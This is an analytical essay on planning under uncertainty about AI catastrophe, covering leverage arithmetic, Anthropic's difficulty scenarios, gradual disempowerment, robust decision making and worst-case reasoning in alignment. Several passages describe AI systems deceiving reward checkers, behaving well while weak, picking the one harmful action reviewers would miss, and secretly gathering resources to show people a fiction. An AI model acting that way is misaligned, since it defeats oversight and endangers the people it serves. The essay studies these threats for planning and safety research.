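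Few people who work on AI risk strictly accept the either-or premise. Mother Jones found in November 2026 that even those most afraid of an AI takeover generally agree that disaster is not inevitable. More people accept a milder version of the premise, that intermediate outcomes are possible but unlikely. For example, a commenter on Richard Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* thinks that either everyone will die or not much will change.

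The milder version doesn't support the conclusion. Under the p(1 − p) rule, leverage is 0.25 in world B and 0.0196 in A and C, so B has more decision weight than A and C together if the planner's credence in it is above about 7%. She can therefore have good reason to aim most of her work at a contested future even if she thinks it very unlikely.

### Why one probability of doom is not enough

If the planner deletes world B from her table but keeps her overall chance of success at 47.6%, she has to give A a weight of 47.5% and C a weight of 52.5%, because 0.475 × 98% + 0.525 × 2% = 47.6%. Leverage is 0.0196 in both remaining worlds, so the average falls from 0.0772 to 0.0196, about a quarter of what it was.

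The reason is a short piece of algebra. Let p be the chance of success in a world, and let m be the average of p over all the worlds, weighted by credence. Leverage in each world is p(1 − p) = p − p², so

average leverage = m − (average of p²).

The variance of p, a measure of how widely the chances of success differ between worlds, is the average of p² minus m². The average of p² is therefore m² plus the variance, which gives

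average leverage = m(1 − m) − variance.

The table applies this to four sets of worlds, each with a 47.6% overall chance of success. The last column gives the benefit of the grant that improves the odds by 10% in every world.

| Worlds the planner thinks possible | Variance | Average leverage | Benefit of the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One world with a 47.6% chance of success | 0 | 0.2494 | 2.38 points |
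| A, B and C | 0.1722 | 0.0772 | 0.74 points |
| A and C only | 0.2298 | 0.0196 | 0.19 points |
| One world certain to succeed, one certain to fail | 0.2494 | 0 | 0 |

This kind of grant can help when the variance is low, because most of her uncertainty is then about how events will turn out within a world. When the variance is high, she is mostly uncertain about which world is real, and the grant does nothing to change that.

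A single probability of doom therefore doesn't show whether safety work is worthwhile. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Two people who accept that estimate could disagree completely about the value of safety work, because a 50% chance is compatible with any average leverage from 0 to 0.25.

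The figure does cap average leverage at m(1 − m), so someone who puts the chance of doom at 99.9% can't expect an average above 0.001. The cap also depends on the p(1 − p) rule. If credence about the necessary effort is equally flat in every world, as in one version of the threshold model, deleting B doesn't change the value of extra work.

Even someone who gives weight only to worlds A and C has a reason to act, because finding out which one is real would help. Suppose a test could identify world C before anyone built the dangerous systems. If the result had a one-in-five chance of persuading governments to stop, and stopping raised the chance of success from 2% to 50%, the test would add about 5 percentage points to the overall chance of success (0.525 × 0.2 × 48), or about 27 times the benefit of the grant.

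### Anthropic's three levels of difficulty

A future can be intermediate in how hard success is, in the events that lead to the result, or in how good the result is. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic thought that making advanced AI safe could be anywhere from very easy to impossible, and divided this range into three scenarios.

In the optimistic scenario, methods that developers already had in 2023 are largely enough to make advanced AI safe. One such method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but people can prevent it with a large scientific and engineering effort. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

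Anthropic's plans depended on how hard alignment turned out to be. If it was easy, the company's alignment work would mainly bring the benefits of AI sooner, and it might turn to helping policymakers with misuse, job losses and shifts in international power. If the difficulty was intermediate, its main task would be to find safe ways of training powerful systems and persuade others to use them. Gradual improvement of existing methods could be enough in the easier of these intermediate cases. In the harder ones, the best hope might be mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the computations inside a model do.

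If the problem is essentially unsolvable, Anthropic's task is to prove it and sound the alarm, so that governments and other institutions can prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. Catastrophe is therefore avoidable even in the pessimistic scenario, if governments can stop people from building such AI.

The worst cases might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, because a dangerous system could behave well while it is weak. Anthropic concluded that it should allow for a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence against one. Its two main research goals were to find better ways of making systems safe and better ways of measuring how safe they are. Such measurements would be very valuable to someone who believed that only the safe and catastrophic scenarios were possible.

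Anthropic expected safety research to matter most in the intermediate scenario. One of its researchers said in 2023 that views within the company varied widely but averaged out to roughly equal probabilities across the range of scenarios. He thought that in relatively easy worlds a piece of work might raise the chance of success from 20% to 30%. The same proportional improvement in the odds would raise a 2% chance to only 3.4%.

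Critics replied that an action that helps in one scenario can do harm in another. For example, training ever larger models to study them is reasonable if alignment is fairly easy but reckless if it is nearly impossible. They also worried that a company that considers all scenarios equally likely could justify almost anything by pointing to a scenario in which it works. The remedy is to estimate the effect of each action in every scenario and add the results, including the negative ones. Another danger is that companies' estimates contain errors, and the companies whose errors are optimistic will be the most eager to build.

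Statements by Anthropic's leaders and staff in 2026 fit the intermediate scenario best. Amodei believes people can build powerful AI safely, which is incompatible with the pessimistic scenario. But according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, he also warned in September that, without sufficient safeguards, AI could within 6 to 12 months be capable of directing swarms of agents that could take over large parts of the internet. This risk would be of little concern in the optimistic scenario.

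The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. This figure alone doesn't show which scenario he thinks is real. Someone could reach it by giving the pessimistic scenario slightly more than a one in ten chance and the optimistic scenario the rest, or by being sure that the intermediate scenario is real and thinking that people will probably solve the problem.

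Anthropic's 2023 rule of taking the pessimistic scenario seriously until it has evidence against it is hard to reconcile with its current scaling policy. A company following that rule would want to be able to stop at any time, but the policy does not promise to delay when close competitors have weak safeguards.

### Lucky escapes and partial warnings

Even if alignment is hard, events along the way could still allow success. Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" placed humanity at the flat bottom of the logistic success curve. In 2023 Karnofsky described the opposite possibility, success without dignity, in which humanity handles AI badly and survives anyway. He gave humanity more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries.

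His story starts with developers building AI of roughly human ability that turns out to be safe. This could happen if training rewards good behaviour accurately and models learn to do what their supervisors want more readily than they learn to fool them. Simple precautions might help, such as training some AI systems to look for faults in others.

Safe systems would then greatly outnumber unsafe ones, and people could use them to work on the remaining problems. The systems might find a general solution to alignment, or produce such clear evidence of danger that governments limit further development. They might also fix enough security holes that people could contain even very capable AI.

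Karnofsky considered three objections, each of which he thought less than 50% likely to be right. AI might far surpass human ability before people could use the safe systems, even human-level AI might have ambitious goals of its own, and a few dangerous systems might be able to defeat many safe ones. These estimates still allow for a lot of pessimism. If each objection independently has a 40% chance of being right, and any one of them would ruin the story, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.6³, or about 22%.

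One of Karnofsky's reasons for hope has weakened since early 2023. Developers then trained their best models mostly to predict text and used little reinforcement learning, which he considered favourable for safety. He guessed that conditions would get worse, and they have, because developers now use much more reinforcement learning on long tasks, and a model can sometimes earn a reward by deceiving whoever checks the result.

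Karnofsky's view has practical consequences whatever the exact odds. People who think only a miracle can save humanity tend to value brilliant new ideas and extra time above everything else. If luck could be enough, many duller improvements also matter, such as better computer security, imperfect monitoring and a good reputation with regulators, because partial protection still prevents some harm.

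Luck may also come as a partial warning, an accident or attack serious enough to change people's behaviour but not so serious that they can't recover. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is an example. Business Standard attributes the sudden agreement among rival AI leaders partly to such incidents, because they involved existing systems, while earlier debates had often been about hypothetical ones.

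A warning helps only if people can act on it, and so far the incidents have changed what companies say more than how fast they work. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole field deliberately, and they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* reports that Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed, said no developer or country was willing to stop alone.

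Warnings also give the planner evidence about which world she is in. Suppose she thinks an incident like July's had a 10% chance of happening in world A, 60% in B and 40% in C. After it happens, she multiplies her credence in each world by the chance of the incident there, then scales the results to sum to 100%. World A falls from 35% to 10%, B rises from 25% to 43%, and C rises from 40% to 46%. Her overall chance of success drops from 47.6% to 32.6%, but her work becomes more valuable, because average leverage rises from 0.077 to 0.120.

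She might instead think that dangerous systems in world C would hide their faults, so that incidents are as rare there as in A. The same attack would then raise her probability for B to 67% and her overall chance of success slightly, to 48.9%. An embarrassing failure can therefore raise the estimated chance of success if the hopeless worlds are the ones where everything seems to go well until the end.

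### Futures that are survivable but poor

The planner has so far counted every future as either a success or a failure. Many futures are worse than she hopes for but much better than extinction. In some of them, people lose control without any attack or revolt.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe such a process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people adopt them. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve human interests, even if each AI system does what its owner wants.

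The process could begin without anyone intending its result, when a company replaces its staff with AI because its competitors have done so. As more companies follow, wages shrink as a share of income, and the state gets more of its taxes from the owners of AI. The state then depends less on the goodwill of ordinary citizens and more on a few companies. Those companies can use their money and AI systems to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to reverse the trend.

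Oil-rich states that hardly need to tax their citizens are a partial comparison. Many of them give citizens little say in government, though political scientists disagree about how far oil is the cause. However, democracies support millions of pensioners who no longer work. A defender of the theory could answer that pensioners still vote and have relatives who work, and that AI might weaken both protections.

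Another objection is that people with honest and capable AI advisers would see the danger and stop in time. But a company or country that refuses to hand decisions to AI could lose to competitors that hand them over, so people might need agreements as well as good advice. David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the Los Angeles Times that people increasingly delegate decisions to AI, including decisions about whom to kill in war. This is evidence that delegation has begun, but nobody has measured how much institutions' treatment of people depends on whether they need those people.

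Gradual disempowerment falls between catastrophe and safety more because of how it unfolds than because of how it ends. Kulveit and colleagues think it could lead to a permanent loss of human influence as complete as after a sudden takeover, or even to extinction. But it could take years, with many opportunities to change course and no single moment when the outcome is clearly settled. Ordinary political work therefore has a better chance of preventing it than of preventing a takeover that happens within a week, though voters may not be concerned without an obvious emergency.

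How much control people keep and how well they live are separate questions. Globaïa charts 34 imagined futures on these two axes. People might live comfortably under AI systems that make all the important decisions, or miserably under a human dictator. Under the planner's definition of success, in which people keep control of their future, the comfortable life is a failure and the dictatorship is a success. MacAskill and Taylor's low values for futures without a takeover also illustrate that avoiding one is only part of a good result.

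Intermediate outcomes change the value of her options. Suppose that in half of the failures in world B, people survive with little control, and that she values that outcome 40% as much as success. Her grant raises the chance of success in B from 50% to 52.4%. That gain was worth 2.4 points when every failure was total, but now it is worth about 1.9, because half of the failures it prevents would have been partly good anyway. A project that turned five percentage points of total failure into survival with little control would be worth 2 points, even without raising the chance of success.

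The study of 24 kinds of AI risk by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland also gives some support to a middle range. Experts rated severity from one (negligible) to five (catastrophic) and, according to IDM, spread their probability over the middle of the scale as well as the catastrophic end. They expected cost-effective precautions to help a great deal and lower every risk, but even then they gave each of the 24 more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

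### The case for only two outcomes

Yudkowsky and Soares give the most serious argument that middling outcomes are unlikely in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train an AI system until it performs well rather than writing its goals directly, so the goals it acquires may match their intentions only roughly. A rough match can be good enough while the system is weak, because people can still correct it. But a superintelligent system could pursue its goals to the limit, and fully achieving even slightly wrong goals would almost always leave no resources for people.

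On this view, being nearly right has no value. Yudkowsky has long compared it to getting nine of the ten digits in a phone number right, which doesn't connect the caller to someone 90% like the person they wanted. The book adds that people will get only one real attempt. Researchers can learn from the failures of systems too weak to kill everyone, but their methods have to work the first time on a system that could. Engineers face a similar problem with a space probe, which they can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs after launch.

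If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, there may be no survivable but poor futures once superintelligent AI exists, and warnings from weaker systems may be misleading. Even so, their case doesn't support the excluded-middle argument, which works only if the probability of catastrophe is also close to 0% or 100% and stays there whatever people do. An election or a rocket launch can have only two possible outcomes, yet the probability of each can be anywhere between 0% and 100%.

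Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is extremely likely if anyone builds superintelligent AI with present methods. Soares told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that he considers everyone's death the most likely outcome. But their prediction is conditional, as the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, indicates. They think people can still choose not to build it, so they look to politics rather than engineering to avoid catastrophe and campaign for an international halt.

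Sceptics in the same article dispute accounts of how AI could kill everyone. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, thinks an attempt to build a deadly virus would probably fail, because one wrong step in a long sequence would ruin it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objects that nobody can test a prediction with so few details. Xing's point is a reason to think one route is less likely, especially for systems only slightly better than today's. It is less convincing against a far more capable system, just as a novice can't rule out losing to a grandmaster by showing that one attack would fail.

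The claim that near misses are worthless is easier to question. Christiano has suggested that an AI system with even a slight concern for people might spare them, since a small share of its resources would keep them alive. Soares has replied that a slight concern acquired by accident would probably be for something other than people as they are and what they want. Neither man can test his claim on existing systems. If Christiano is right, though, some failures of alignment would leave humanity alive but powerless, an outcome the two-way view leaves out.

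### AI as normal technology

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI behind the two-way view. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Methods can improve quickly, but the later steps are slow, particularly where mistakes are dangerous and regulators require evidence of safety.

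Slow adoption would give people time to find and correct faults. Narayanan and Kapoor expect accidents, misuse, job losses and concentrated power, and they recommend resilience, which means limiting damage and recovering from it when prevention fails. They oppose drastic attempts to restrict AI to a few trusted developers, because depending on a few systems would make the world more fragile. They also doubt that greater intelligence automatically brings power over the world, since people can limit a system's access and monitor its actions.

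Their view gives world A more credence, because they consider an AI takeover unlikely. It also changes what "safe by default" means, since a 98% chance of success in world A may depend on thousands of people doing their jobs. Flying, for example, became safe through decades of accident investigations, inspections and better design. Someone who correctly predicted in 1930 that air travel would become safe would still have been badly mistaken to conclude that investigators weren't needed.

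The essay's argument is weakest for AI research itself. Hospitals and banks may adopt AI slowly, but an AI company can use a new system as soon as it exists. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 17 of 25 leading researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for internal use. If so, slow adoption in the wider economy would do little to slow the development of more capable AI. METR's findings at Anthropic also suggest this, though most of the evidence behind them is secret.

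In the 25 interviews, researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at AI companies. Company staff see unpublished results, but they also have money and reputations invested in rapid progress, so neither group's view is clearly more reliable.

Both accounts could be true, but of different periods. AI might spread like a normal technology for years, with many partial failures and repairs, until some system becomes capable enough for Yudkowsky and Soares's argument to apply. In that case, effort could still improve the odds of avoiding catastrophe in the years before that point.

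### What the AI Impacts survey can show

The latest AI Impacts survey gives some idea of how many researchers take a middle view. Hanania reports that a quarter of them put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 1% or less, and a quarter at 25% or more, with some as high as 100%. According to Portfolio, 51% put it at 10% or higher.

So the answers don't form two camps, one sure of safety and the other sure of doom. But a researcher can give a moderate answer and still believe that every world is certain either to be safe or to end in catastrophe, and the survey didn't ask about this. If a researcher who answers 10% thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% in every world, average leverage is 0.09. If he thinks one world in ten is certain to end in catastrophe and the rest are certain to be safe, it is zero.

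Differences between researchers' estimates don't settle the matter either, since one may answer 1% and another 50% because they disagree about the same world rather than imagine different ones. Low answers may also already assume that people will act. A commenter on Hanania's post suspects that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. If so, using their forecasts to argue against regulation would undermine the assumption behind them.

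Who is asked and how the question is worded can greatly change the answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event on the subject started, the audience gave a median answer of about 50% to a question adapted from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. AI researchers had given 5%. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may have led people to imagine that nobody would intervene.

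The 2023 survey is more informative about intermediate outcomes because researchers divided a total probability of 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table's figures come from *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

| Long-run effect on humanity | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 23% |
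| Good overall | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad overall | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 9% |

On average, researchers put 68% of their probability on the three middle rows. Most of them also thought both extremes were possible. In the published paper, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that 59% of those who expected more bad than good gave an extremely good result at least a 5% chance, and almost half of those who expected more good than bad gave an extremely bad result at least that chance.

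This is fairly strong evidence that most AI researchers in 2023 didn't think only two outcomes were possible. It is weaker evidence that they were right, because the survey measures opinion on an unprecedented event, and a researcher who publishes on image recognition may never have examined Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. The table also covers only how good the outcomes might be, so it doesn't show how hard they are to change. Someone could expect a mildly bad future and think nobody can change it.

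Two other questions in the latest survey come closer to what the planner wants to know. In one, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more research on AI safety, which suggests they think it could help. When asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Most therefore seem to think a different pace would improve humanity's prospects, but they disagree about whether it should be faster or slower. They answered about a year and a half before the incidents of July 2026.

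## Choosing a plan when the probabilities are disputed

The planner has used her own credences in all her calculations so far, which are 35% for world A (safe by default), 25% for B (contested) and 40% for C (nearly hopeless). Many informed people would reject those figures. Suppose she now advises a coalition of governments, which can change the odds far more than her foundation could. Its members agree on what each plan would achieve in each world, but they disagree about how likely each world is.

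The coalition can pay for a very large programme of safety research, slow AI development, or do some of each. Slowing development helps most in C, where people badly need time, and does a little harm in A, for instance by letting a less careful country catch up. All the numbers are invented.

| Plan | Success in A | Success in B | Success in C | Expected success | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
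| Research | 99% | 75% | 2% | 54.2% | 2% | 10 points |
| Slowing development | 96% | 58% | 12% | 52.9% | 12% | 17 points |
| Mixture | 98% | 69% | 6% | 54.0% | 6% | 6 points |

Each of the last three columns corresponds to a different decision rule, and each rule selects a different plan. Expected success, calculated with the planner's credences, is a quarter of a point higher for research than for the mixture.

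Small changes in credence reverse that result. If she keeps the ratio of A to B fixed, the mixture overtakes research once C passes about 44%, and slowing overtakes the mixture at about 49%. Nobody can estimate the probability of C that precisely. *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty*, a set of university lecture notes, warns that maximising expected performance can give "brittle answers" when the probabilities are unreliable. The notes also cite Lempert and Schlesinger's point in 2000 that whoever controls the probability assumptions controls the policy conclusion.

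Near the switching point, a small change in probability can reverse the choice of plan, but a wrong choice does little harm. If C has a probability of 50%, for example, slowing beats research by only 0.6 points. The dispute is more serious when credences are far apart. A member who gives C 20% thinks slowing would be 5.1 points worse than research, while a member who gives it 60% thinks slowing would be 2.5 points better.

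### Maximin and minimax regret

Under maximin, people choose the plan whose worst result is best. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the rule in the 1940s. In the coalition's table, every plan does worst in world C, so the maximin choice is slowing, which has the highest chance of success there, at 12%. The members can apply the rule without agreeing on any credences.

The drawback is that maximin compares plans only by their worst results. If slowing gave a 13% chance of success in A and B, instead of 96% and 58%, maximin would still select it, because its worst result, 12%, is better than the other plans' 6% and 2%. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which covers economic models of climate change, finds maximin often too conservative for this kind of reason.

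Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, selects the plan whose largest regret is smallest. A plan's regret in a world is the difference between its result and that of the best available plan in that world. The regret for research is 0 points in A and B, where it is the best plan, and 10 in C. Across the same three worlds, the regrets for slowing are 3, 17 and 0 points, and those for the mixture are 1, 6 and 6. The rule therefore selects the mixture, whose largest regret is 6 points, compared with 10 for research and 17 for slowing.

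Whatever credences a member of the coalition holds, she will think the mixture's expected success is at most 6 points below that of the best plan on the list. The gap is usually smaller. The member who gives C 20% puts the mixture 1.7 points below research, and the one who gives C 60% puts it 1.3 points below slowing. Each expects the mixture to do better than the other's favourite plan.

People can also average over the uncertainties they can put probabilities on and minimize maximum regret over the rest. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) does this with 100 climate-economy models. It averages over the uncertain numbers inside each model, then looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across the models, because nobody knows how likely each one is to be right. The coalition's table has the same structure. The 75% for research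 in world B is a probability, so the members need to agree on the chances within each world even if they never agree on how likely each world is.

### How the list of plans and worlds affects the choice

Suppose somebody proposes a forced shutdown of the entire AI industry. It would raise the chance of success in C to 30%, but it could start a war, so it would lower the chance to 60% in A and 30% in B. Because a better result is now possible in C, the largest regret rises to 28 points for research, 24 for the mixture and 18 for slowing. The shutdown's largest regret is 45 points, in B, so it ranks last under minimax regret. Adding it still changes the top-ranked plan from the mixture to slowing.

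The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection to the rule in 1954. The shutdown doesn't make slowing work any better or the mixture any worse, even if proposing it taught the coalition, as a defender could argue, that C is less hopeless than it looked. A member who wanted slowing could get it by proposing a plan that nobody would adopt.

Maximin does worse here because it selects the plan with the best worst case. That plan is the shutdown, which has only a 40.5% overall chance of success under the planner's credences.

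The list of worlds matters at least as much. If the coalition removes C, research is the best plan in both remaining worlds, and all three rules select it. Members who want to remove C as too unlikely are judging its probability, and so are those who want to keep it. Including every conceivable world wouldn't help, because every plan fails completely in some conceivable world, and maximin would then rate them all at zero.

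So these rules require fewer probabilities than expected value does, but someone still has to decide which possibilities are serious. That is easier to agree on, because two people who put C at 20% and 60% would both consider it serious.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making uses computers to test plans against far more futures than a person could consider. Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed it at RAND in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) for decisions under "deep uncertainty", where people don't know, or can't agree on, how the important forces interact, how likely different values of the key variables are, or how good the various outcomes would be.

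The analysis begins with four lists: the actions that decision-makers could take soon, the uncertain factors outside their control, the measures of success that different groups care about, and the possible relationships that connect these. It then goes through a cycle:

- A computer combines the lists into hundreds to millions of scenarios and calculates how a proposed plan does in each.
- It searches for the scenarios in which the plan does badly, and analysts work out what those have in common.
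- People revise the plan to deal with the failures and test it again.

The aim is a plan that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of futures, by the standards of people with different values, even if it isn't the best plan in any of those futures. Unlike maximin, the method doesn't let a single terrible scenario determine the choice. If a plan fails in a small set of scenarios, analysts can point this out and ask the decision-makers whether they can accept it.

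Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century. No fixed level of effort to reduce pollution proved robust. They next tried setting a near-term milestone, found the futures in which that went wrong, and arrived at a plan with a "safety valve". *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes a safety valve for climate policy that requires emissions to fall but eases the requirement if the cost gets too high. The plan did better because it could change with events, unlike the three fixed plans in the coalition's table.

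Analysts return to probabilities at the end of the process, with a more manageable question. Once they know in which futures a plan fails, they can ask how likely those futures would have to be before a different plan was better. For the coalition, these switching points are 44% and 49%. Members who put the probability of C at 10%, 25% and 40% would all choose research, so they don't need to settle their disagreement.

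*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a project proposal on LessWrong, explains the method with the board game Othello. A player does better to test general strategies on billions of simulated games than to plan the whole game around her opponent's most likely sequence of moves, because one unexpected reply would make that plan useless. Always turning over as many pieces as possible fails badly. Keeping as many moves open as possible works fairly well, but tends to go wrong in the endgame. She can start playing with that strategy while her team prepares for the situations where it fails.

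The method's main difficulty with AI is that nobody has a tested model of how governments, companies and very capable AI systems would interact. Othello has known rules, so every simulated game could really happen. If a simulation of AI leaves out something important, such as AI systems that hide their abilities, running it more times won't correct the omission. Analysts can vary the assumed relationships as well as the numbers, but they can only try relationships they have thought of.

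### Applications to AI policy

Sytsma (2025), in *Managing AI's Economic Future*, applied this method in full to the economics of AI. He tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation in thousands of simulated futures, varying how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity and how much tasks depend on one another. He scored each package partly by its regret. All the best packages included strong incentives to improve processes that are already automated, whether the goal was faster growth or less inequality. Packages differed more on whether to encourage replacing workers in new tasks. The result is robust within his economic model, which doesn't cover loss of control over AI.

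The latest application to extreme risks appears to be *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026), in which Mengesha, Collins and colleagues ask what governments should be able to do in any AI crisis. They avoid forecasts partly for historical reasons. Influenza topped the British government's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the government's preparations didn't allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, such as COVID-19. Britain's national security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than once in 100,000 years.

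Mengesha and colleagues considered four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, extreme concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyberattacks using AI. Within each kind, they varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intends the harm, to make the scenarios as different as possible. They then listed 65 actions a government might need to take, such as containing an AI system already in use. For each action in each scenario, they asked whether it would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it, whether anything could replace it, how much it would help, and how much it would harm others.

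Five decision rules were used to rank actions from the ratings. One counts the scenarios in which an action helps without doing serious harm, and another counts only the existential scenarios in which no other action could work. Most of the rules produced nearly the same ranking, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. If this result holds up, a government could start preparing before its members agree about probabilities or how cautious to be.

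The result is very preliminary. The team rated only 13 of the 65 actions, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. Some of the agreement is built into the rules, because four of the five count an action if it has at least a moderate effect. The fifth requires a major effect and gives a very different ranking. Containing a deployed system comes first, passing in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions passes in only 4%.

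Mengesha and colleagues gave every scenario equal weight, but admit that the mix of scenarios in a collection still creates hidden weights. An American set of 15 emergency scenarios included 12 about terrorism, which skewed the list of abilities the government thought it needed. When several scenarios fitted the same combination of features, the team chose the more severe, so their own collection leans towards severe cases. Maximin and minimax regret are less vulnerable to overcounting similar scenarios. If the coalition wrote three versions of world C with identical results, neither the worst result nor the largest regret would change, but a rule that counted scenarios would count C three times.

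Simpler versions of the same approach need no ratings. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a July 2026 workshop in Washington where the organisers asked 46 leaders from AI laboratories, unions and other organisations to look for actions worth taking in either of two very different futures. This is a good way to find plans that rivals can support, but it can't show that those plans would also work in a third future.

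### Worst-case reasoning in alignment research

Alignment researchers often assume that whatever can go wrong will go wrong, which sounds like maximin or pessimism. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) that people have several different reasons for making this assumption and often confuse them.

One reason is the presence of an adversary. Suppose an AI system could take any of 100 harmful actions, and human reviewers would catch all but one. A system that picks at random gets past them 1% of the time. But a system that is trying to get past them, and can identify the action they would miss, will choose it, so blocking most of its options achieves very little.

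Unlike an adversary, the process that trains an AI system is not designed to produce a dangerous one. It adjusts the system step by step to improve its score. If half of the systems it could arrive at were safe, people would have about a 50% chance of getting a safe one. The risk therefore depends on how common the dangerous systems are, and showing that one could exist proves little. Shlegeris thinks researchers often treat training as though it were an adversary.

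Unlikely dangers can also be too numerous to ignore. He doubts that a terrorist will join the team that labels training data and corrupt the data, but he thinks there may be a hundred other possibilities about as likely. If each of a hundred independent dangers has a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 39%. Removing half of the dangers lowers that chance to 22%.

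These are all reasons to expect bad results, as is people's tendency to be too optimistic about their plans. Other reasons for assuming the worst have nothing to do with pessimism. Cryptographers who design a method of private communication assume that someone reads every message. They know this is seldom true, but a method that works under that assumption will also work when fewer messages are read. Alignment researchers may likewise assume that nobody can inspect the inside of a model, because they want a method that works without inspection.

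A commenter on the post added that the worst case is often much simpler to think about than a realistic one. Describing an eavesdropper realistically requires specifying which messages she reads and how often, while in the worst case she reads them all.

The remaining reason is leverage, as in the p(1 − p) rule. Shlegeris thinks many prominent alignment researchers put the chance of doom well below 50% and therefore work on unexpectedly bad worlds. By the same reasoning, people who think doom is likely should work on unexpectedly good ones. He credits Mary Phuong with reducing the subject to two questions: when to believe that things will go badly (credence), and when to concentrate on the worlds where they do (decision weight).

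Paul Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) is an example of worst-case work that makes no forecast. Christiano wants a way to train AI that doesn't produce systems that deliberately deceive people and resist correction, whatever researchers discover about how AI systems learn. He proposes a method and then tries to tell a story in which it fails. If the story contradicts itself or known facts, he tries other details. If it remains plausible as he makes it more concrete, he rejects the method and looks for another.

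One of Christiano's stories is about training an AI system on people's ratings of the futures its plans would produce. The system might find a plan that secretly gathers resources and uses them to show people a fiction, which can look much better than any real future. Christiano thought this would probably happen eventually, but he was far from certain. That was enough for him to reject ratings alone as a solution to the worst plausible case. Someone could accept his argument and still expect the method to work for years.

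Christiano doesn't need to know the probability of a failure, but he has to decide which failures count as "plausible", and a stricter or looser standard would change which methods he rejects. Maximin depends in the same way on which worlds are listed. A researcher who follows Christiano's approach also risks rejecting ten methods that would each have worked nine times out of ten, and never finding one that always works.

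Searching for a general solution does have an advantage over the coalition's use of maximin, because it doesn't commit anyone to a policy. If the search fails, people can still use an imperfect method. But the cryptographers' reasoning depends on the solution to the hard case being just as good in the easy ones. Encryption meets this condition, apart from requiring some extra computation, but slowing development doesn't, since it is the best of the three original plans in C and the worst in A and B.

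### When to concentrate effort and when to spread it

A mixture can look prudent, which is often the only reason people recommend it, without having the highest expected success. If each euro were as useful as the last, splitting the money could never beat the best single plan, and an even split between research and slowing would give the average of the two, 53.55%. The mixture does slightly better than that, at 53.95%, because the first part of the money spent on each plan does more good than the rest. This effect is too weak for the mixture to beat research alone.

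Diminishing returns matter far more to a whole field than to one small donor. Suppose the first €10 million spent on research adds 1 point to the overall chance of success, the next adds 0.9, the next 0.8, and so on. The first €10 million spent on slowing development adds 0.7 points, and each further €10 million also adds 0.1 less than the one before. A field that spends €100 million on research gains 5.5 points. If it spends €70 million on research and €30 million on slowing development, it gains 6.7.

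If others have already spent €50 million on research and €50 million on slowing, a donor with €100,000 should give all of it to research. The next €10 million would add 0.5 points through research and 0.2 through slowing, and her donation is too small to change those figures. Most members of the field can concentrate on one thing, and the field still ends up with a mixture because they respond to one another's choices, as in Ord's division of work between early and late arrival dates.

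Differences in skill lead to the same arrangement. Suppose a machine-learning researcher can do three units of technical research a year or one of diplomacy, and a former diplomat can do the reverse. If each splits the year equally between the two, they do four units in total, two of each. If each does only what they are better at, they do six, three of each.

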